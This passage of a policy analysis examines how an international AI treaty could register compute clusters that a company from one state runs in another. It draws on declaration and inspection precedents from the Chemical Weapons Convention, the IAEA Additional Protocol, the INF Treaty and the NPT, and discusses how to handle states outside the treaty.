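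The host's report has to be as detailed as the owner's, even though its officials may not be able to enter the base. To deal with this, OPCW's *A. Declarations* requires the host to arrange with the other government for both reports to reach the OPCW, or to explain why it cannot. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* also requires the host to make "the fullest efforts" to have the weapons removed within a year.

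This would work well for a military cluster at Al Dhafra. The United States would declare the number of chips, and the UAE would report an American cluster on the base and either pass on the figures or explain that it could not get them. If the UAE truthfully reported that it had asked for the figures and been refused, the treaty body would still learn that the cluster exists and which government to approach.

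### Japan's abandoned weapons in China

The Convention also requires two states to declare abandoned chemical weapons, meaning those that one state left on another's territory after January 1, 1925 without the host's consent. The host declares the weapons on its territory, and the state that left them declares what it abandoned and must also destroy it.

Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical shells and other munitions in China at the end of the Second World War. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665, a difference of less than 0.01%, according to OPCW (2025). About 77% had been destroyed by then, and the OPCW's Executive Council was still considering progress reports on abandoned weapons in early 2026, according to OPCW (2026).

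These figures show that two states with a difficult history can keep nearly identical records of the same objects, but they are weaker evidence that having two reports catches mistakes. China and Japan work together to recover the weapons, have a joint plan for destroying them and meet with the OPCW, which carried out 13 inspections in China in 2024. Their figures probably match because they compare records, and any weapon that neither state has dug up is missing from both totals.

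Four parties have reported abandoned weapons on their territory, but only Japan has reported leaving any on another party's territory. In the other three cases, the state responsible may be unknown, may dispute the claim, or may not want to pay for the cleanup.

A state that admits to abandoning chemical weapons must destroy them, so it has a good reason not to declare them. If a home state's declaration automatically counted against its own limit, the United States would have a similar reason to leave out the Abu Dhabi cluster. An AI treaty should therefore count the cluster against the same state's limit, whichever government declares it.

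### Nuclear research in another country

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives the agency more information than older safeguards agreements do. This includes information about research on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not involve nuclear material, which inspectors could easily miss. Article 2.a(i) requires a state to report such research "carried out anywhere" if the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls it, or if someone does it on the state's behalf. Article 2.b(i) also requires a state to make every reasonable effort to report certain sensitive research, such as work on uranium enrichment, that takes place on its own territory without its funding or control.

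If the US government paid a private laboratory in Abu Dhabi to study enrichment, both states would report the project, the United States because it was paying and the UAE because the laboratory was on its territory. The two reports would complement each other, since the UAE might know only that the laboratory existed, while the United States would know what the work was for.

Article 2.a(i) is a better precedent for declaration by the home state than anything in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it requires a state to report activities anywhere in the world. But the requirement applies only when the government is involved. If an American company paid for the research itself, the United States would have to report it only if the government had specifically authorized or controlled the work.

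The same wording would cover a cluster that the Pentagon paid for in Abu Dhabi, but probably not one that OpenAI ran for ordinary customers. Licensing the export of a commercial cluster's chips doesn't seem to mean that the United States "specifically authorized" the cluster, though a lawyer could argue that it does. The license authorizes the shipment rather than what the company later does with the chips, and approved companies in the UAE no longer need a license.

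An AI treaty could copy another of the Protocol's rules more directly. When a state exports certain nuclear equipment, it reports the shipment to the IAEA, and the importing state has to confirm the details only if the agency asks. This gives the IAEA much of the benefit of a second report without making every importer file one.

### Why exporters and importers disagree

The best evidence on whether double reports catch errors comes from the chemical trade. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare each year how much of each listed chemical they exported to and imported from every other country, and the OPCW compares the two sides' declarations. Each flow should appear in both with about the same quantity, but most do not.

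The table gives the results for chemicals on the Convention's second and third lists, which have many peaceful uses. The figures come from the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the OPCW's report on 2024.

| Year of the trade | Transfers above the reporting threshold | Transfers that did not match | Share | States involved |
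|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Two declarations are mismatched if their quantities differ by more than the chemical's reporting threshold, or if one country declared a quantity above the threshold and the other declared nothing. The threshold is 30 tonnes for chemicals on the third list and one tonne for most chemicals on the second. A difference of 31 tonnes therefore counts as a mismatch whether the countries traded 40 tonnes or 4,000.

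OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes many causes of discrepancies, most of them mundane. Officials enter liters as kilograms or confuse kilograms with tonnes. "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. When a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter may declare the cargo in one year and the importer in the next, so their declarations don't match in either year. Some exporters name a country that the chemical only passed through.

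National rules also differ. The Convention applies the threshold to a country's total exports, but a country might ask a company to report only if that company exports at least a tonne. In the OPCW's example, the exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state declares 2.6, because the exporting state's figure omits 1.4 tonnes from companies that each sold less than a tonne.

The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reports that when the OPCW reviewed states' explanations for mismatches in 2015, the most common causes were differences in national measures and in how states collected the data. Some states cannot collect this data reliably. In July 2020, according to the OPCW, only 62% of parties had laws that fully covered reporting on transfers of second-list chemicals, and 63% had them for third-list chemicals.

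Some mismatches do expose real errors. In another of the OPCW's examples, one state declares 55 tonnes of exports and the other declares 20 tonnes of imports. The exporter checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different listed chemical. A mismatch can also reveal shipments through a free port (an area with relaxed customs rules) that the local government did not know about. A single declaration would not have revealed either problem.

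There seems to be no public record of how many mismatches led to a correction, or whether any exposed illegal trade. But a check that flags about two-thirds of all large transfers is not much use for finding the few suspicious ones. Officials who get hundreds of alarms a year, mostly about punctuation and dates, will come to expect a harmless explanation.

Shared customs codes have not solved this. The 33 most traded of these chemicals got their own international codes in 2017, which should have made them harder to confuse, but the mismatch rate was 66% that year and slightly higher in 2019 and 2023. Countries may have been slow to adopt the codes, but the codes could not have fixed differences in thresholds or dates anyway.

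The first list, which includes nerve agents, has a far better record. Parties declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and in 28 of them both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. This figure shows only that both sides reported the transfer, not that their quantities agreed, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, these transfers are few, and states must give advance notice of them and report each one separately.

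### Making two cluster reports comparable

Clusters resemble the first-list transfers more than the bulk trade. Large clusters are far less numerous than shipments of industrial chemicals, each cluster has an address, and governments usually know about it long before it opens. Clusters also do not pass through third countries. If both states had to use the same identifier for a cluster from the planning stage, a mismatch rate near 70% would be surprising.

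The two states' declarations could both be correct and still differ if they were made on different dates. If the United States updated its figures on March 1 and the UAE on April 1, and the operator installed 20,000 chips in between, the totals would differ by 20,000. The treaty should require both states to report the number of chips installed as of the same date.

The two states could report different totals for the same cluster if they convert chips to H100-equivalents differently. Suppose the cluster has 40,000 chips of a newer type. If the United States rates each chip at 2.5 H100-equivalents and the UAE rates each at 2, they will report 100,000 and 80,000 H100-equivalents. It would be safer for both to report the model and number of chips and let the treaty body do the conversion.

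The treaty body also needs a sensible tolerance for differences between the two declarations. If it followed the OPCW and used the reporting threshold, which is 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft, the tolerance would be 0.016% of the Abu Dhabi cluster. Operators constantly replace broken chips, so nearly every large cluster would be flagged. A tolerance of 1% or 2% of the declared size would probably be better, with a fixed minimum for small clusters.

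The OPCW's procedure for settling mismatches is worth copying. The OPCW gives each mismatch a unique code so that the two governments can discuss it without mentioning classified details. When a state finds certain kinds of error, the corrected figure in its reply automatically amends its declaration, which avoids another round of paperwork.

A harder problem is that the two reports may come from the same source. An exporter and an importer of chemicals are often separate companies with their own records, but the UAE and the United States might both get their figures for the Abu Dhabi cluster from one database at the parent's headquarters. If that database were wrong, or the company lied, both reports would be false but would still match. The UAE's report is a useful check only if it rests partly on other evidence, such as customs records, electricity use or inspectors' samples of serial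 numbers.

If the sources are reasonably independent, two lists can even help the treaty body estimate how many clusters are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose home states declare 90 foreign-run clusters, host states declare 80, and 72 are on both lists. The hosts have found 72 of the home states' 90, or 80%. If they have found 80% of all such clusters, the true number is:

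80 ÷ 0.8 = 100.

The two lists together contain 98 different clusters (90 + 80 − 72), so about two are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because a company that hides a cluster from one government will usually hide it from the other too. This estimate requires both lists, with identifiers that show which clusters are on both.

Two reports would be a lot of work for a cluster of 20 chips. The treaty could require them only above a certain size, say 10,000 H100-equivalents. For smaller clusters, it could follow the Additional Protocol's approach and have one state declare the cluster and the other confirm the details when asked. If two reports of a large cluster still disagreed after 90 days, the treaty body could ask the host to let inspectors in to count the chips.

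## When the host or home state has not joined the treaty

The UAE and the United States will both have to declare the Abu Dhabi cluster only if both join the treaty. If only one joins, the treaty body can count on one declaration at most, and it may get none if the rule gives the duty to the other state.

Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state, meaning a non-party, "without its consent". Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it to and it accepts in writing. The UAE could therefore ignore a treaty it had not joined. The United States could still promise to report what American companies do in the UAE, because the promise would bind only the United States.

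The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that a party must declare the chemical weapons it has abandoned abroad, even in non-party states, although it generally does not have to destroy them there. The party can declare these weapons without the other state's permission, which it would need to destroy them.

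### Four combinations of party and non-party

The table shows who would have to declare the Abu Dhabi cluster. The combined rule gives the duty to both states.

| Host state (UAE) | Home state (United States) | Territorial rule | Nationality rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | UAE | United States | Both |
| Party | Non-party | UAE | Nobody | UAE |
| Non-party | Party | Nobody | United States | United States |
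| Non-party | Non-party | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The table assumes that a company's home state is the state where its ultimate parent is headquartered. If the treaty instead used place of incorporation, and the operator were a UAE subsidiary, a nationality rule would fail whenever a territorial rule did.

The combined rule leaves out a cluster only if neither the host state nor the home state has joined the treaty. Suppose that, of the world's foreign-run clusters, 80% are in party states and 90% are run by companies from party states. A territorial rule would leave out 20% of the clusters and a nationality rule 10%. If the host state's membership were unrelated to the home state's, a combined rule would leave out only 2% (20% × 10%).

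The home state's declarations would matter most while the treaty had few parties. If the United States were the only party, adding American companies' sites abroad to those on American soil would raise the register's coverage from 54% of world computing capacity to about 76%, by Richardson and colleagues' rough estimate.

In practice, the combined rule would probably leave out more than the 2% in the example above, because a company that wants to stay off the register can choose where to build and where to incorporate.

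### Moving out of reach

Few companies would move a data center worth billions of dollars to avoid filing a form every 90 days. They would have a much stronger reason to move if the treaty also limited how they could use the chips. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that limit. The Abu Dhabi cluster has 6,250 times as many chips, so it could reach the limit in less than three hours if the work divided evenly among them. A state outside the treaty could attract companies by advertising that it had no such limit, much as some countries attract shipowners with easy registration.

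The table lists five moves a company headquartered in a party state could make, and whether any party would still have to declare the cluster after each one.

| Move | Territorial rule | Nationality by incorporation | Nationality by parent's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a cluster in a non-party state through a branch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Build it there through a local subsidiary | No | No | Yes |
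| Keep a cluster in a party state but transfer it to a subsidiary incorporated in a non-party state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Move the group's headquarters to a non-party state but leave its clusters in party states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sell a cluster in a non-party state to a local company and rent computing time from it | No | No | No |

A rule based on both the cluster's location and the parent company's headquarters would cover the first four moves. To escape it, a company would have to move both its headquarters and its clusters to non-party states.

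The last move is much easier. In the Abu Dhabi example, the Emirati firm that owns the building could buy the chips, hire the same engineers and become the operator, and the American company would then be only a customer. To cover this, a treaty could require parties to report any large amount of computing power that their companies rent in non-party states. The MIRI draft does part of this by requiring parties to report large training runs by anyone within their jurisdiction, but it would not cover a company that used the rented chips only to run existing models.

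### Chips that are already in a non-party state

The MIRI draft deals with non-parties mainly by keeping AI chips away from them. Article I allows only parties to "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI requires the treaty body's approval for every sale or transfer. The draft sets a presumption of approval for chips that move within or between parties, and a presumption of denial for chips going to non-party states or "entities outside a Party State". Scher and colleagues regard legal access to chips as a reason for states to join.

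These rules would work well for future clusters but are much less clear about existing ones. Suppose the treaty enters into force with the United States as a party but not the UAE, and the American company has already been running its 100,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi for a year.

Article VI concerns sales and transfers, so it would not cover those chips, which have already arrived. It would probably stop the company from importing replacements, so the cluster would shrink and become outdated. That could take a while, since AI chips typically last a few years.

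Article I might cover them, but in the draft "Parties" are states, and the American company is not a state. Read literally, the article would forbid private companies to own powerful AI chips anywhere. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because they would let private owners keep large data centers that accept monitoring. The word must therefore also cover companies that belong to a party in some way. The American company may keep running the cluster if nationality determines which party a company belongs to, but not if location does.

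The stricter reading seems more likely. Article I allows the use of such chips only under international supervision, and supervisors could not enter the site without the UAE's consent. But the article doesn't specify who would have to shut the cluster down, or by when.

If an American company runs a cluster in the United Arab Emirates and the UAE has not joined the treaty, the cluster probably wouldn't be in the register. If "within their jurisdiction" in Article V means territory, no party has to list the cluster. If the phrase also covers nationals, the United States must list it and make sure that inspectors can get in. Without Emirati consent to inspections, the United States could comply only by making the company close the cluster or move the chips, so the entry wouldn't last.

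Even bringing the chips home from a non-party to a party could be awkward. Article VI has no presumption for or against such transfers, although the parties would probably want them.

The treaty body would almost certainly know that the cluster existed, because intelligence agencies can easily find one of that size. Article X encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI activities in non-party states but does not require it. Parties must also offer asylum to whistleblowers, so an engineer in Abu Dhabi could report the cluster and leave the country. But satellite images and an engineer's account are a poor substitute for a list of serial numbers that the operator updates every 90 days.

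Article XII would allow parties to act against dangerous AI development in non-party states. They would normally start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The parties would agree not to treat such actions as aggression, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, that agreement would not take away any of the UAE's rights. Force would also make little sense against a cluster run by an American company, since the US government could order the company to report it or turn it off.

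A host that joined and then left would face stricter rules than one that never joined. Under Article XV, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and allow every covered cluster on its territory to be removed or permanently disabled. The American company would therefore lose its cluster if the UAE withdrew, but might keep it if the UAE had never joined.

Adding one sentence to Article V would fill the gap in the register. It would require each party to declare the clusters that companies headquartered on its territory run in non-party states, with the usual details and updates. The duty to admit inspectors would have to be separate, because the home state cannot fulfill it alone.

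### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for inspecting one state's facility on another state's territory rely on two definitions in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A "Host State" is a state that has another state's facility on its territory, whether or not the host has joined the treaty. The "Inspected State Party" is usually the party on whose territory the inspection takes place, but if a party has a facility in a host state, that party is the inspected one.

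Part II of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers three of the four combinations:

| Whose site | Whose territory | What the parties must do |
|---|---|---|
| A party's | Another party's | The site's state is responsible for the inspection, and the host helps inspectors reach the site |
| A party's | A non-party's | The site's state takes "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in |
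| A non-party's | A party's | The host takes the same measures if the site is in a place that the non-party controls |

The second row covers cases where a party fails through no fault of its own. Suppose the United States had a chemical site on a base in the UAE, and the UAE were outside the Convention (it is in fact a party). The United States would have to ask the UAE to admit the inspectors. If the UAE refused, the United States would not be in breach as long as it could show that it had done its best. In a challenge inspection, which one party can demand if it suspects another of cheating, the United States would also have to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in some other way, such as by providing records.

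These rules would not cover the cluster in the Abu Dhabi example, because a private company runs it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the negotiators took a "facility of a State Party" to mean military bases and other government sites. The state where a private plant stands is responsible for both declaring it and having it inspected. If an American company ran a chemical plant in a non-party state, no government would have to open it to inspectors. An AI treaty that copied these rules would need to extend them to company sites.

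The Convention deals better with the opposite case, in which only the host is a party. The host must still give inspectors access to a foreign company's plant. The exception in the third row applies only to places that the non-party controls, such as a military base. If an AI treaty had the same rule and the UAE joined without the United States, the American company could not refuse an inspection on the grounds that its own government had not joined.

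State-owned companies are harder to classify. The negotiators could not agree on whether a party "controls" a chemical agent if a company it partly owns develops the agent in another country. The same question would soon arise under an AI treaty, because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company Humain. If Humain ran a cluster in a non-party state, it would be unclear whether Saudi Arabia had to treat the cluster as a government site. The treaty could settle this by specifying the ownership share above which a company's clusters count as the state's own.

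### Soviet inspectors in Western Europe

A host state can agree to inspections under a treaty without joining it, as five European countries did for the INF Treaty. On December 8, 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States had missiles or missile bases in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, none of which was a party to the treaty. On December 11, all five signed an agreement with the United States to let Soviet inspectors in.

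HMSO's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), the British government's edition of the text, sets out the procedure:

1. The Soviet Union notifies the United States of an inspection, and the United States immediately tells the host who is coming and when.
2. The host approves the flight within 90 minutes of learning that the Soviet side has filed a flight plan.
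3. The inspectors land at an agreed airport, which in Britain was the Greenham Common air base.
4. At least an hour before they leave the airport, the United States tells the host which site they will visit.
5. The host makes sure that they arrive within nine hours of the Soviet Union naming the site.

The hosts kept considerable control over inspections on their territory. They could have the United States reject an inspector who had a criminal record or whom either country had expelled. They could examine the inspectors' equipment, choose the route and nominate an escort. The United States needed their agreement before accepting any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them. The hosts took on only the obligations they had expressly accepted, and the United States remained "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for its sites.

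If the UAE stayed out of an AI treaty, it could sign a similar agreement allowing inspectors to visit American-run clusters in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would not have to declare clusters run by Emirati companies or limit what those companies trained. The treaty body would hold the United States responsible for the visits. The UAE might also want a direct promise from the treaty body, for instance to keep locations secret. Britain set a precedent for this when it exchanged separate notes with the Soviet Union about the inspections.

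The INF case differs from an AI treaty in two important ways. The missiles belonged to the US government, which could order its soldiers to open the gate, but it would need a law to make a private company admit inspectors. The five hosts were also close allies that wanted the treaty to succeed. A state that stayed out of an AI treaty because it disliked inspections would be much less likely to sign a similar agreement, so the INF case is good evidence about willing hosts but little evidence about reluctant ones.

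### Taiwan

Taiwan might be unable to join an AI treaty. Most governments do not recognize it as a state, and China, which claims it, would probably be a founding member. Yet the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips. If the parties applied the MIRI draft literally, they would by default refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to TSMC, which could eventually cut off much of their own chip supply.

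Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. They note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but has repeatedly said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. Taiwan could likewise declare its clusters and chip factories to an AI treaty body, and accept inspectors, without becoming a party.

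Taiwan ran a secret weapons program despite the nuclear arrangement. The United States pressed it into ending the program after a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected there in 1988. Taiwan gave way largely because it depended on American protection. A similar arrangement for AI would also need China's approval, because under the MIRI draft both China and the United States could veto the treaty body's decisions.

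### Declarations and side agreements

If the host state has not joined the treaty, the easiest remedy is for the home state to declare the cluster without any inspection, because the operator already has the figures and the host does not have to do anything.

The treaty body would mostly have to trust the company. Satellite images provide only a rough check, because a site's power use is consistent with a wide range of chip counts. For the Abu Dhabi cluster, they would expose a declaration of 10,000 H100-equivalents as false, but not one of 60,000. The chip maker's sales records would narrow the range. The host's secrecy laws could still block a report.

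A side agreement with the host would solve both problems, but the parties would have to negotiate one with every non-party host, and each host would want something in return. If the UAE could get American chips and data centers without accepting any limits on its own companies, it would have little reason to join. Neighbors that had joined might then doubt that joining was worthwhile.

Side agreements can also expire. The INF basing agreement ran for a fixed 13 years, which was long enough because the missiles were being scrapped. A side agreement covering an AI cluster should last as long as the cluster does.

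### Supplying chips on condition of a declaration

Parties could also refuse to supply chips for a cluster unless somebody declared it. Article III(2) of the NPT similarly forbids parties to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. This condition applies even if the buyer has not joined the NPT.

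Scher and colleagues cite this article as a precedent for their embargo on non-parties, but the article makes a conditional offer. Such an offer gives a non-party a reason to declare its chips, because it can have more of them if they are in the register. Under an embargo, it has fewer chips and doesn't have to declare any. The MIRI draft could accommodate a conditional offer because its presumption of denial is not an absolute ban, so the treaty body could approve shipments to a non-party that opened the cluster to inspectors.

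India's nuclear program shows the value and the limits of such conditions. India never joined the NPT, but the IAEA inspected the American-built reactors at Tarapur because the United States had made safeguards a condition of supply. Canada had earlier supplied a research reactor in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Conditions therefore need inspections to back them up. Conditions also cover only what the supplier provides, so India could build other reactors that the IAEA did not inspect.

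AI chips suit this approach because only a few companies can make the best ones. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that researchers like computing power as a basis for regulation partly because suppliers can withhold it. Under one proposal in the review, by Robert Trager and colleagues, states could also refuse to import products made with the help of AI if they came from countries that did not meet international standards.

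When a buyer rejects the condition, the supplier would lose the sale to a competitor that does not impose it. If the United States required declarations and China did not, a non-party could buy from Huawei. The condition would also not immediately affect chips that a country already had, though its operators would have to accept it when they needed replacements.

A condition on chip exports is the only remedy here that could bring a cluster into the register when neither the host nor the home state has joined. Suppose an Indian company wanted to run Nvidia chips in the UAE, and neither country was a party. The United States could allow the sale only if one of the two governments agreed to declare the cluster and the UAE agreed to admit inspectors. If China was also not a party, and the governments refused and the company bought Chinese chips instead, the treaty body would have to rely on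 satellites and whistleblowers.

### A ban on operating in non-party states

The harshest remedy would be to forbid companies from party states to run large clusters in non-party states. The United States could enforce the ban against the parent company at home, although a UAE court might refuse to apply it to an Emirati subsidiary, as the Dutch court did in *Sensor*. A ban would give hosts a strong reason to join, because they could lose existing data centers as well as future ones.

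It would also be very expensive. The chips in the Abu Dhabi example would have cost around $3 billion at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give for H100s. The building, the power supply and the customers' contracts would add to that cost.

The company could recover some of the money by selling the cluster to an Emirati firm, but this would defeat the purpose of the ban. The same chips would keep running in the same building, with a non-party as both host and home state (the fourth row of the first table instead of the third). The treaty body would also lose access to the American parent's records.

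The parties could forbid such sales too, as Article VI of the MIRI draft probably would. The company would then have to ship 100,000 chips out of the country or destroy them, but the UAE could stop the shipment at customs or seize the chips.

A milder ban would apply only to new clusters. Existing ones could keep running as long as the home state declared them, and a non-party host could get the ban lifted by signing an inspection agreement like the one for the INF bases.
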